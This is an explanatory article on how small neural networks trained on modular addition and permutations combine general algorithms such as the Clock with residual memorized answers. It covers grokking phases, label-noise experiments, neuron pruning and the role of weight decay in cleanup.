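# Coexisting and redundant mechanisms in small neural networks

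## Modular addition and the tidy solution

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives the right outputs on a set of examples, but it doesn't force the network to reach its answers in only one way. The same weights can carry out two or more computations that favor the same output, and some of these may be redundant, meaning the network could lose one and still answer correctly. This is hard to study in a large model because nobody has a full list of the computations inside it. Tiny networks trained on arithmetic are easier. Researchers have worked out in detail what a trained network does for one such task, modular addition, and that case is the standard of comparison for messier networks.

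Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. Clocks work this way with p = 12. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1. With p = 113, the modulus in the best-studied network, 100 + 50 gives 37.

### The task and the network

For a modulus p there are p² questions, so the whole task fits in a square table. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, set up the version that most later work follows. They trained a small network on some entries of such a table (the training set) and tested whether it could fill in the rest (the test set). A network that has only memorised the training answers will do badly on the test set. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 7 is next to 6, so it has to learn any relationships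 between numbers from the equations.

The networks in question are mostly one-layer transformers, the smallest version of the design behind today's language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one that takes three symbols as input, a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign. The computation runs in four stages:

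1. **Embedding.** A learned table converts each number into a list of 128 values, in effect a point in a 128-dimensional space.
2. **Attention.** Four attention heads carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average of the two, and the weighting depends on which numbers a and b are.
3. **MLP.** The multilayer perceptron is a bank of 512 neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of what has arrived, passes it on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise.
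4. **Logits.** A last set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into 113 logits, one raw score for each candidate answer. The candidate with the highest logit is the prediction.

### Loss, weight decay and grokking

Training needs a number to push down, and here that number is the cross-entropy loss. It converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that lands on the correct answer c*:

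$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{logit}(c^*)}}{\sum_c e^{\text{logit}(c)}}$$

The loss is an average over the examples. A network that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers has a loss of about 4.73. A confident and correct network has a loss close to zero but never exactly zero, so it can always lower the loss by moving the logits further apart, and larger weights are an easy way to do this.

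Weight decay has the opposite effect, shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each training step (0.1% with the settings Nanda and colleagues chose). A weight stays large only if updates from the loss keep offsetting this shrinkage.

Power and colleagues found that networks trained this way can jump to high test accuracy long after they have fitted the training data, which they called grokking. In their most dramatic example, division modulo 97 with half the table as training data, the network fitted the training set almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy barely rose before 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near one million. The finding has held up well. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained five one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 from different random starting weights, with 20% of the table. All five reached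 99% training accuracy within 4,000 steps and 99% test accuracy between 32,000 and 80,000. Attention does not cause the delay, since networks made only of MLP layers lagged by 45,600 steps on average, compared with 50,800 for the transformers.

What does matter is how much data the network sees and how hard something presses on its weights. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments with p = 113, one-layer transformers grokked when they saw 30% to 50% of the table. With 60% or more they generalized straight away, and with 10% or 20% they had not generalized after 40,000 passes through the data. (Manir and Rupa's networks managed with 20%, though two of the five needed more than 70,000 steps, so the failures may partly reflect where the runs stopped.)

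The evidence on weight decay is slightly less consistent. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization (pressure toward simpler solutions), such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Yet the million-step run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that sudden spikes in the loss, which are common in such runs, act as a hidden regularizer. Too much weight decay may also prevent grokking. Manir and Rupa report that one type of four-layer MLP grokked in all five runs with weaker weight decay but never with stronger weight decay. They attribute the failure to weight decay preventing the network from fitting even the training set, but width and learning rate also differed between the two settings, so weight decay may not be the only cause.

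### The Clock algorithm

Power and colleagues plotted the symbols their networks had learned and found that modular arithmetic tended to produce circles and cylinders, a clue to what networks learn through grokking. Nanda and colleagues then recovered a full algorithm from the weights of a trained transformer and called it Fourier multiplication. It is now more commonly called Clock, a name from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

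The algorithm places the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, with the number a at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The frequency k is a whole number that sets the angle between consecutive numbers. On an ordinary clock face, p = 12 and k = 1, so consecutive numbers are 30° apart. With p = 113 and k = 14, they are about 44.6° apart, and counting up from 0 until reaching 0 again takes fourteen full turns.

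**Step 1: place the inputs on the circle.** The embedding represents a by the two coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and b likewise.

**Step 2: add the angles.** The network never handles angles directly, only coordinates, so it relies on the school identities for the sum of two angles. With $\theta$ for the angle $w_k a$ and $\varphi$ for the angle $w_k b$, so that $\theta + \varphi$ is the angle of a + b, they read:

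$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

**Step 3: compare the sum with every candidate answer.** For each candidate c, the network computes

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

This is largest, exactly 1, when c lies at the same angle as a + b.

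**Step 4: add up the frequencies.** The network does all this for several values of k at once, and the logit of c is proportional to a weighted sum of the results:

$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Taking the remainder requires no extra computation. For 100 + 50 and the candidate 37, a + b − c is 113. This corresponds to k complete turns of the circle, and the cosine of any number of complete turns is 1.

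On the clock face, 10 and 3 sit at 300° and 90°. Their sum is 390°, the same direction as 30°, where the number 1 sits. Candidate 1 therefore scores 1, candidates 2 and 12 score 0.87, and candidate 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. The gap between the right answer and its neighbors is modest here, and it is far smaller for a single frequency on a circle of 113 numbers. This is why trained networks add several waves that all peak together only at the right answer.

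Steps 1, 3 and 4 are easy for a network. Step 1 is a table lookup, and steps 3 and 4 are weighted sums, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers that the output weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and an ordinary layer of weights only adds. Attention heads can multiply, because a head scales the content it carries by an attention weight, and both can vary with the inputs. In the network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely, two of the four heads multiplied waves this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two mostly amplified the embedding, and the MLP neurons did the rest of the multiplying.

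### One network taken apart

That network, their main one, has p = 113, so its table holds 12,769 pairs. It trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs with weight decay set to 1. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here is also one training step.

To find the circles, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the network's weights. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of the 56 distinct frequencies possible with this modulus, only six had noticeable strength in the embedding. The later parts of the network used only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers named the key frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using waves of just one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. A weighted sum of five cosines, with five coefficients to fit, accounted for 95%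 of the variation in the logits, which number about 1.4 million across all pairs and candidates.

A good fit does not prove that the network depends on what fits, so researchers test this with ablation, in which they remove or replace part of the network and see what gets worse. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss noticeably. The ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the cosines and sines of these frequencies were also necessary, since removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly. Keeping the key frequencies and deleting every other wave in the logits *lowered* the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The five frequencies are therefore sufficient for the task, and the other waves slightly worsened performance.

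Four more runs with the same settings but new random starting weights also ended in the Clock, each with a different set of three or four key frequencies. None of this explains why training should find waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that a network's ability to represent addition with waves does not imply that training must discover them, and it looks for the cause in statistics of the training pairs.

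### Three phases of training

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for its first traces in the training run. They defined two measures to do this, both based on ablating the logits.

**Restricted loss** is the loss that remains when one keeps only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, plus a constant, and throws away everything else. If it is low, the Clock circuit can do the task on its own. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation.)

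**Excluded loss** is measured the opposite way, by deleting the key frequencies and computing the loss on the training pairs only. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the possible frequencies, so deleting a few should barely affect them, while the loss of a network that depends on the Clock will rise sharply. A low excluded loss therefore suggests memorization, and a rising one suggests growing dependence on the general rule.

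| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat and low | flat and high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the memorization phase, training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting its examples without the frequencies it will later rely on. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the ordinary loss curves look flat, but the two new measures keep changing. Excluded loss rises, which means that the network is relying less on stored answers and more on the Clock, even for the training pairs. Restricted loss begins to fall. The sum of the squared weights also shrinks, which suggests that weight decay is driving the change.

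Grokking, the sudden success on unseen pairs, happens during the cleanup phase, when training removes the memorizing circuits. The general circuit forms earlier, but interference from the memorized answers keeps the network from succeeding on unseen pairs until cleanup. The coexistence of a general rule and memorized answers is therefore an ordinary stage of training, even for a network that ends up with a tidy solution.

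Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay. Storing answers takes more weight as the number of examples grows, while a rule takes the same weight however many examples it covers, so at equal training loss, weight decay favours the rule. A variation with p = 53 fits this account. That table has only 2,809 pairs, so there is much less to memorize, and the networks never generalized with weight decay at 1 but did with it at 5.

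Both measures require the key frequencies of the finished network, so nobody can compute them for a run whose outcome is still unknown, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Memorization was over by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the role of weight decay but complicates the order of events. He and colleagues trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 23, with 75% of the pairs and weight decay at 2. They also found three stages, but theirs are memorization followed by two stages of generalization. In the first generalization stage, each neuron's strongest frequency keeps growing while weight decay prunes its weaker ones, so building and pruning overlap. Test loss drops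 sharply during this stage while the overall size of the weights is still growing, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network it was shrinking during the drop. From about step 10,000, weight decay takes over and slowly brings test accuracy toward perfect. He and colleagues describe the memorization as a distorted version of the wave solution rather than a plain list of answers. It answers the training pairs and their mirror images (b + a for a + b) and fails on everything else. The account in which a network builds the rule and then deletes the memory fits one well-studied network, but it may be too neat for others.

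### Three departures from the tidy picture

Many trained networks do not reach the same solution as Nanda and colleagues' main network. Their outcomes fall into at least three kinds with different causes, so "messy" is too broad a label for them.

Residual memorization is example-specific computation that survives alongside a general rule because the balance of training pressures kept it from being fully removed. One can look for it by comparing how the network processes training pairs and unseen pairs.

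A network may also have learned another algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with constant attention tend to learn what they call the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle and reads the answer from the direction of the midpoint, avoiding the multiplication in step 2. Such a network can answer every question in the table correctly and retain nothing from memorization, but its logits will still not fit a Clock, because its architecture favors a different algorithm.

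The main network also has five circuits that run the same algorithm at different frequencies. Weight decay strong enough to remove most of the stored answers did not remove any of these circuits, because together they separate the right answer from the wrong ones better than any one of them could alone.

These differences matter when someone tries to simplify a network. Stronger weight decay is reasonable to try against residual memorization. But a network that runs the Pizza algorithm has nothing to remove, and deleting one of the five copies from the main network increases its loss.

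## Memorized answers that remain beside a general rule

Residual memorization is example-specific computation that can survive beside a general rule. It may be as small as a slight increase to one logit. For example, a network might run the Clock on every pair and also slightly raise the logit of 37 whenever it receives 100 + 50, because that pair was in its training set. This increase doesn't help with pairs the network never saw.

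Unlike ordinary overfitting, residual memorization need not cause a gap between training and test accuracy. If the rule gives the right answer a large enough lead, stored answers can shift the logits without changing any prediction, and test accuracy stays at 100%. Residual memorization also differs from a spare copy of the rule, such as a Clock circuit at a fifth frequency, which favors the right answer on both training and unseen pairs.

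This suggests a test. Remove the suspect part, then measure the loss separately on training pairs and on unseen pairs.

| What the removed part was | Loss on training pairs | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | rises | falls or stays the same |
| A copy of the rule | rises | rises |
| Interference unrelated to the training set | falls or stays the same | falls or stays the same |

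Privacy researchers use a similar comparison in attacks that try to work out whether a given example was in a model's training data. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) notes that popular versions of these attacks rely on trained models tending to give larger outputs on training examples than on new ones.

### Leftovers in the tidy network

The Clock does not fully account for even the main network studied by Nanda and colleagues. Of its 512 neurons, 79 have less than an 85% fit to a single frequency, and removing the waves at all but the five key frequencies from the logits reduced the loss by 70%.

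The 79 neurons are weak evidence of memorization. The 85% threshold is arbitrary, and a neuron at 80% falls below it while computing mostly the same thing as the neurons above it. Nanda and colleagues also removed everything from each neuron except its waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and the loss fell by 77%, so the rest of what the neurons computed was not necessary for correct answers.

The 70% drop in loss is harder to interpret because the original loss was only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. The probability on the right answer was already within about two parts in ten million of 1, so the deletion had no wrong predictions to correct. If all 112 wrong answers had equal logits, the deletion would have widened the gap between the right and wrong logits from about 20.0 to about 21.2.

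Either stored answers, which would interfere on unseen pairs, or imprecise arithmetic could explain the improvement. The neurons only approximate the multiplication that the Clock needs, so they produce unwanted waves on every pair, seen or unseen, and deleting those waves would also lower the loss. There is some direct evidence of such imprecision. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the curved function that sets the attention weights with a straight-line fit, the loss also fell, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷, and that change has no obvious connection to stored answers.

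Their other networks give a further reason not to equate "unexplained" with "memorized". A network that trained on 80% of the table generalized straight away, so one would expect it to have little memorization left over. Yet cosines at its key frequencies explained only 64% of the variation in its logits, against 95% in the main network and 99% in a network that saw 70% of the table. (The analysis may have missed a frequency in the 80% case, as it found only two.)

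The test above would help here, but Nanda and colleagues report the effect of the deletion on unseen pairs without a matching figure for the training pairs. Imprecision is the simpler explanation, because the arithmetic is already known to be imprecise.

Later parts of the network barely use the sixth frequency in the embedding. This frequency looks more like an unused piece of another copy of the general rule than like memorization, because a wave across all 113 numbers holds no information about which pairs were in the training set.

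### Forcing a network to memorize

With correct labels, a stored answer and the rule agree, so they are hard to tell apart. To separate them, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, used addition modulo 97 and replaced the answers for a share of the training pairs with random numbers. The rule gives a different answer for nearly all of these pairs, so the network can match the wrong labels only by storing them.

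Their main network is an MLP with 500 neurons and no attention. Each neuron looks up one weight for a and one for b, adds them, and squares the sum. A last set of weights turns the squares into 97 outputs. Squaring (a "quadratic activation") replaces the usual activation and makes the mathematics tractable because squaring a sum multiplies its parts. If a neuron's weights place a at angle A and b at angle B, then

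$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = \cos^2 A + \cos^2 B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$$

The network needs the term cos(A + B) for addition, and the other terms are by-products. Andrey Gromov, who co-wrote the paper, had already worked out a full set of weights that solves the task this way. Each neuron's weights form a cosine wave, and the waves have different phases (starting points), so the by-products mostly cancel when the network sums over many neurons. The cancellation becomes exact only as the number of neurons grows without limit.

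So for this network, researchers know before training what the weights of a general solution look like. In the run that Doshi and colleagues examined most closely, the training set was half the table, about 4,700 pairs, and 35% of the labels (roughly 1,650) were random. They trained the network for 2,000 steps on the squared error between its outputs and the labels, with no weight decay or other explicit regularization. It answered unseen pairs almost perfectly and also reproduced nearly all of the wrong labels.

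### Scoring each neuron

To find out which neurons did what, Doshi and colleagues needed a number for how wave-like a neuron's weights are. They borrowed the inverse participation ratio (IPR) from physics. It takes a list of weights, applies a Fourier transform to get the strength $|\tilde w_j|$ of each frequency, and computes

$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_j |\tilde w_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |\tilde w_j|^2\right)^2}$$

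The fourth powers reward concentration. Two extreme cases show how it behaves for p = 97.

- **A pure cosine.** The usual complex Fourier transform represents a cosine of frequency k by two equal entries, at k and at 97 − k. If each has strength s, the ratio is 2s⁴ / (2s²)² = 1/2.
- **A flat spectrum.** All 97 entries have strength s, so the ratio is 97s⁴ / (97s²)² = 1/97, or about 0.01.

One divided by the IPR is therefore the number of entries that take part, 2 in one case and 97 in the other. Random weights have an IPR of about 0.02. The IPR can reach 1 only if a single entry is nonzero, which happens for a cosine only under a transform that drops the mirror-image half of the spectrum. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for a, one for b and one for the outputs, and its score is the average of their three IPRs.

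In the network that had learned both the rule and the wrong labels, the neurons' IPR scores formed two clusters, a high one close to the scores of the known general solution and a low one. Doshi and colleagues hypothesized that the high-IPR neurons implement the rule and the low-IPR neurons store the wrong labels.

### Pruning from each end

They tested this by deleting neurons one at a time, which is called pruning. When they started with the neurons that had the lowest IPR, accuracy on the wrongly labeled pairs fell steadily, while accuracy on unseen pairs and on correctly labeled training pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy leveled off near 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. When they started with the highest-IPR neurons, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, but the network kept reproducing the wrong labels.

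In the second experiment, losing the wave-like neurons damaged the rule and spared the wrong labels. This rules out an explanation that the first experiment left open, that wrong labels are fragile and losing any neurons would destroy them first.

Low IPR is not exactly the same as memorization. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. When Doshi and colleagues looked at the loss instead, they found that with little or no weight decay, low-IPR neurons also help cancel the by-products of squaring, which 500 neurons are too few to cancel perfectly. Pruning these neurons removes some stored answers but also makes the general computation less exact, so the test loss rose and fell during pruning instead of steadily improving. Low IPR alone therefore doesn't show that neurons in a network with correct labels hold memorized answers.

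### Six outcomes of training

Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 17 training set sizes and 19 proportions of wrong labels, at several strengths of regularization, and sorted the results by accuracy. Training accuracy here means agreement with the labels the network was given, including the wrong ones. With 35% wrong labels, a network that follows the rule everywhere gets about 65% on its training set and 100% on the test set. They call this "inversion" because test accuracy is normally lower than training accuracy.

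| Outcome | Test accuracy | Training accuracy, with 35% wrong labels | What the network has learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | the rule and the wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | 70% to 90% | the rule and some of the wrong labels |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 70% | the rule, with wrong labels overruled |
| Memorization | below 90% | at least 90% | the training labels only |
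| Forgetting | below 90% | below 90% | the rule, and then nothing |
| Confusion | below 90% | below 90% | neither well at any point |

When the network trained on half the table with 35% of the labels wrong, changing only the weight decay produced four of these outcomes: coexistence at 0, partial inversion at 5, full inversion at 15 and forgetting at 20. In the forgetting case, the network first generalized, but weight decay then kept shrinking the weights until the network stopped working. Confusion came from very heavy dropout, which leaves too few active neurons to store the labels. The network memorized without learning a rule when the training set was very small or the share of wrong labels was very high.

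Coexistence and inversion are less distinct in the network's logits than in the table. Doshi and colleagues plotted the logits for individual pairs with wrong labels and found two peaks in every case, one at the wrong label and one at the true answer. Under coexistence, the wrong label's peak was higher. Under partial inversion, the two were about level, and under full inversion, the wrong label's peak was much lower but still visible. So a network can appear fully general when judged by its accuracy while its logits still show traces of particular training examples, which is residual memorization in the strict sense.

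Full inversion also makes cleanup easy to see. With regularization, the network first reached high accuracy on the training and test sets. Its training accuracy then dropped from near 100% to roughly the share of training labels that were correct, as it lost the stored answers. If every label had been correct, losing the stored answers would have left training accuracy unchanged.

### Removing memories or turning them down

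Regularization can get rid of the wrong labels in two ways, and a look at accuracy would not distinguish them.

As weight decay or dropout gets stronger, the low-IPR cluster shrinks and the high-IPR cluster grows, until hardly any low-IPR neurons remain under full inversion. Doshi and colleagues describe this as converting memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing finished networks trained under different settings, so it is stronger evidence that the mix of neurons changes than that individual neurons switch from memorizing to generalizing.

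They suggest that dropout works through redundancy. Addition modulo 97 has 48 distinct nonzero frequencies, so a network of 500 neurons could have about ten neurons for each. If dropout switches off one neuron, others at the same frequency can compensate, whereas a memorized answer that depends on a particular combination of neurons fails.

Batch normalization (BatchNorm) is different. It rescales each neuron's output to a standard range and then multiplies it by a factor that the network learns. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with and without it on 65% of the table, with 20% wrong labels. The two networks had similar spreads of IPR, so the low-IPR neurons were still there. But the learned factors were small for low-IPR neurons and large for high-IPR ones. BatchNorm had turned the memorizing neurons down without removing them. (Training in small batches of 64 helped too, since smaller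 batches favored inversion even without BatchNorm.)

The difference matters because a suppressed memory can come back. Doshi and colleagues saw something like this under partial inversion, where weight decay had weakened the stored answers without eliminating them. When they pruned the high-IPR neurons from such a network, its accuracy on the wrong labels rose, because the rule had been overriding the stored answers.

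How well these methods work depends on the network. In one-layer transformers and three-layer MLPs, weight decay was essential for full inversion. Dropout mostly produced confusion, and BatchNorm only helped the rule and the wrong labels coexist. In the three-layer MLP, low-IPR neurons near the input survived BatchNorm, which may be why the memorized wrong labels did too.

### Do stored answers have their own neurons?

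Doshi and colleagues concluded that the network stores the rule and the wrong labels in separate sub-networks. Later experiments suggest that the separation is only partial.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer MLPs on half of the addition table modulo 113, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. They used the usual activation instead of squaring, cross-entropy loss, and widths from 17 to 4,097 neurons. They then compared two ways of extracting the rule. The first kept the best neurons and dropped the others, much as Doshi and colleagues had done. The second kept every neuron but filtered its weights to leave only the strongest frequency.

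Filtering improved accuracy far more than selecting neurons did. Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, filtering recovered near-perfect accuracy on unseen pairs, and what it removed could still reproduce much of the wrong labeling. Filtering the selected neurons afterward did not raise accuracy to the same level, so the discarded neurons must have held useful pieces of the rule in their strongest frequencies and memorized material in their weaker ones.

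This conflicts with the pruning results less than it might seem to. The network that Doshi and colleagues pruned already answered unseen pairs almost perfectly, so they only had to show that pruning could remove the memorized wrong labels without harming the rule. Recovering a rule that the wrong labels have obscured is harder. Neurons seem to specialize only partly, but Liu and Lu also found that in wide enough networks, the best set of neurons for the rule and the smallest set that could reproduce the wrong labels did not overlap.

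Filtering requires knowing that the rule is made of waves. It also does not split the network into two parts that add up to the original, because each neuron's activation is not a simple sum. The separation was rougher in a transformer, where Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output weights. Accuracy on the wrong labels fell from 100% to 36.8%, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

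A network can contain the general rule even when it appears to have learned nothing general. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained 256-neuron MLPs on 30% of the table for p = 97. When 30% of the labels were wrong, the networks got 0.40% of unseen pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Swaroop then read off each neuron's frequency and phases and replaced its weights with ideal waves. The rebuilt networks got 95.8% right. The same procedure applied to random weights scored no better than chance, so the procedure did not supply the answer by itself. Setting all the waves to equal strength could have promoted neurons that hardly mattered in the original networks, but keeping the learned strengths gave similar results for finished networks.

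Stored answers can also depend on the rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on ordinary addition of four-digit numbers, with 5% of the labels wrong. The network first learned the rule and gave correct answers even for the wrongly labeled sums, then later learned the wrong answers. In the finished network, Du and colleagues converted the contents of intermediate layers directly into predictions of the first digit. On wrongly labeled sums, layer 2 gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorized one about 10% of the time. By layer 3, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

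The network memorized wrong answers through small exceptions in neurons it already used for the rule. For example, the training set wrongly gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108. One influential neuron's activation on this sum fell from 2.07 before the network memorized the wrong answer to 0.18 afterward, while its response to other sums kept the same broad pattern. When Du and colleagues put the earlier activations back into the later network, it lost much of its memorization and its accuracy on unseen sums returned to 100%.

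Here the memory is an adjustment to the general computation and has no separate circuit, so removing a suspected part is a less straightforward test than it seems. In a second task, the network had to chain two facts about people. Removing the intermediate answer damaged the memorized wrong answers as well as the correct ones, although a pure lookup would not have needed that intermediate answer. An investigator who saw damage to both could mistake the stored answers for part of the rule.

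### What happens when the labels are correct

An obvious objection to relying on these experiments is that wrong labels force the network to memorize. The training set contains about 1,650 of them, so a network that had learned only the rule would have a large training loss, which it could reduce only by storing the exceptions. On this view, the rule and the memorized answers coexist because the training data require both, not because cleanup failed.

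I think that objection is right about the coexistence outcome. It weakens the comparison between outcomes less, because the labels were just as wrong in the runs with weight decay at 15, and those networks followed the rule instead. Whether memorized answers remain depends on how the benefit of storing an example compares with the pressure against it. With correct labels the benefit is far smaller, since the rule already gives the right answer, so the amount of memorization in these networks is weak evidence of how much remains in an ordinary one.

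Swaroop's networks trained with no wrong labels answered 99.98% of unseen pairs correctly, and about 233 of their 256 neurons had strongly periodic input weights. The other 23 or so had weaker connections to the output, and zeroing them changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average across 15 runs. If these neurons hold memorized answers, the answers have almost no effect on predictions. The neurons might equally hold nothing in particular, and accuracy is too coarse a measure to tell, because it doesn't change when the logits shift but the top answer stays the same.

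Liu and Lu found a larger effect. Keeping only each neuron's strongest frequency generally raised accuracy on unseen pairs, particularly in large networks, even when all the training labels had been correct. Something in the weaker frequencies was therefore causing errors. Their default weight decay was 0.1, a tenth of Swaroop's, and weaker decay may leave more memorized answers in place. But the networks also differed in width and in how much of the table they were trained on.

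This is the best evidence so far that leftover memorized answers can matter even without wrong labels, but it is ambiguous in the same way as the 70% drop in the main network of Nanda and colleagues. Filtering removes both stored answers and imprecise arithmetic, and removing either would improve results on unseen pairs. To separate the two effects, one could apply the filter to a network trained with correct labels and check whether its loss rises on training pairs and falls on unseen pairs.

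## Why cleanup can stop short

Memorized answers can remain beside a general rule for two reasons. Training may have ended before weight decay finished removing them, in which case more steps would clear the rest. Or the network may have settled into a mixture of rule and memorized answers that has a lower total loss, including the weight decay penalty, than the rule alone, in which case more training at the same settings won't remove them. In either case the network can answer every unseen pair correctly, and a snapshot of the weights doesn't show which reason applies.

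### Cleanup that needed more time

Cleanup can take far longer than it did in the main modular-addition network. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Given two reorderings, the network must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Five objects have 120 reorderings, so the table of all pairs has 14,400 entries. The main network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and no attention, and was trained on 40% of the table for 250,000 epochs with a weight decay of 1. Its general rule represents each reordering as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the two matrices. The Clock is a special case of this rule, because adding two angles is equivalent to multiplying two rotation matrices.

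Chughtai and colleagues tracked restricted and excluded loss and found the same three phases on a much longer timetable.

| Phase | Addition modulo 113 (epochs) | Permutations of five objects (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | 0 to 2,000 |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | 2,200 to 87,000 |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | 87,000 to 120,000 |

Memorization took about the same time in both networks, but cleanup took seven times as long in the permutation network. A researcher who stopped training at epoch 100,000 would have found a working rule alongside partly removed memories. One who stopped after 40,000 epochs, as Nanda and colleagues did with their networks, would have missed the cleanup altogether.

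A temporary plateau in the test loss can also look like a stable mixture. In another run from different starting weights, the test loss fell, leveled off while a further general circuit formed around epoch 100,000, and then fell again.

Long after cleanup ended in the main permutation network, part of its logits also still didn't match the matrix algorithm's predictions. Keeping only the part that the algorithm predicts lowered the final test loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced their network's logits with the best-fitting sum of Clock cosines, the loss fell by about 80%. In both networks, the part removed could come from leftover memorization or from imprecise multiplication by the neurons.

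### How long to wait

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the wait depends on the training settings. The sweep covered 384 configurations of an MLP with two hidden layers: two tasks (addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97), three widths, and four values each of training share, learning rate and weight decay. The learning rate sets the size of each update. Of the 384 runs, 28 became unstable, and 297 of the other 356 passed 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. For those 297, Kataria fitted

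$$T \propto H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64}$$

where T is the number of steps to 95% test accuracy, H the width, D the share of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay.

| What doubles | Exponent | New waiting time, as a share of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | −2.04 | 24% |
| Weight decay | −0.64 | 64% |
| Learning rate | −0.50 | 71% |
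| Width | −0.27 | 83% |

The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T, or 82% with terms for interactions between settings. When Kataria left out all runs at one value of a setting and predicted them from the rest, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Kataria ran most configurations only once. For repeat runs of ten configurations, Kataria reports a spread of at most 18% of the average time, but the accompanying table includes one fast configuration with a spread of 68%.

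These times also measure when accuracy jumps, and a network can pass 95% accuracy before cleanup has removed all its memorization. The formula is therefore a better guide to when cleanup starts to show than to when it is safe to stop training.

Nearly every network in the sweep grokked with weight decay at 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that below a critical value of about 1, memorization becomes a stable end state. The 150,000-step training limit makes this hard to judge. By Kataria's formula, cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the time to grok by about 4.4, so any network that needs more than roughly 34,000 steps at 1 would not grok within the limit at 0.1. Some networks did grok at 0.1, which also suggests that many of the others only needed more time.

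### What happens while the loss is flat

Weight decay keeps changing a network after it has fitted the training data, even though the loss stays nearly constant. Musat (2025) worked out the direction in which the network changes in *The Geometry of Grokking*.

A network with more weights than it needs can fit its training set in many ways. The weight settings with zero training loss form a surface in the space of all settings. Musat proved that close to this surface, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it. The loss therefore keeps the network near the surface but has little effect on movement along it. Weight decay moves the network along the surface in whichever direction shrinks its weights fastest.

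Musat's smallest example has two weights and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit the example perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches about (0, 2) within ten steps. The output is then twice the second number, which is right for 1 + 1 but wrong for 1 + 3. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights to about (1, 1), which is ordinary addition. The sum of the squared weights falls from 4 to 2, while the training loss stays close to zero.

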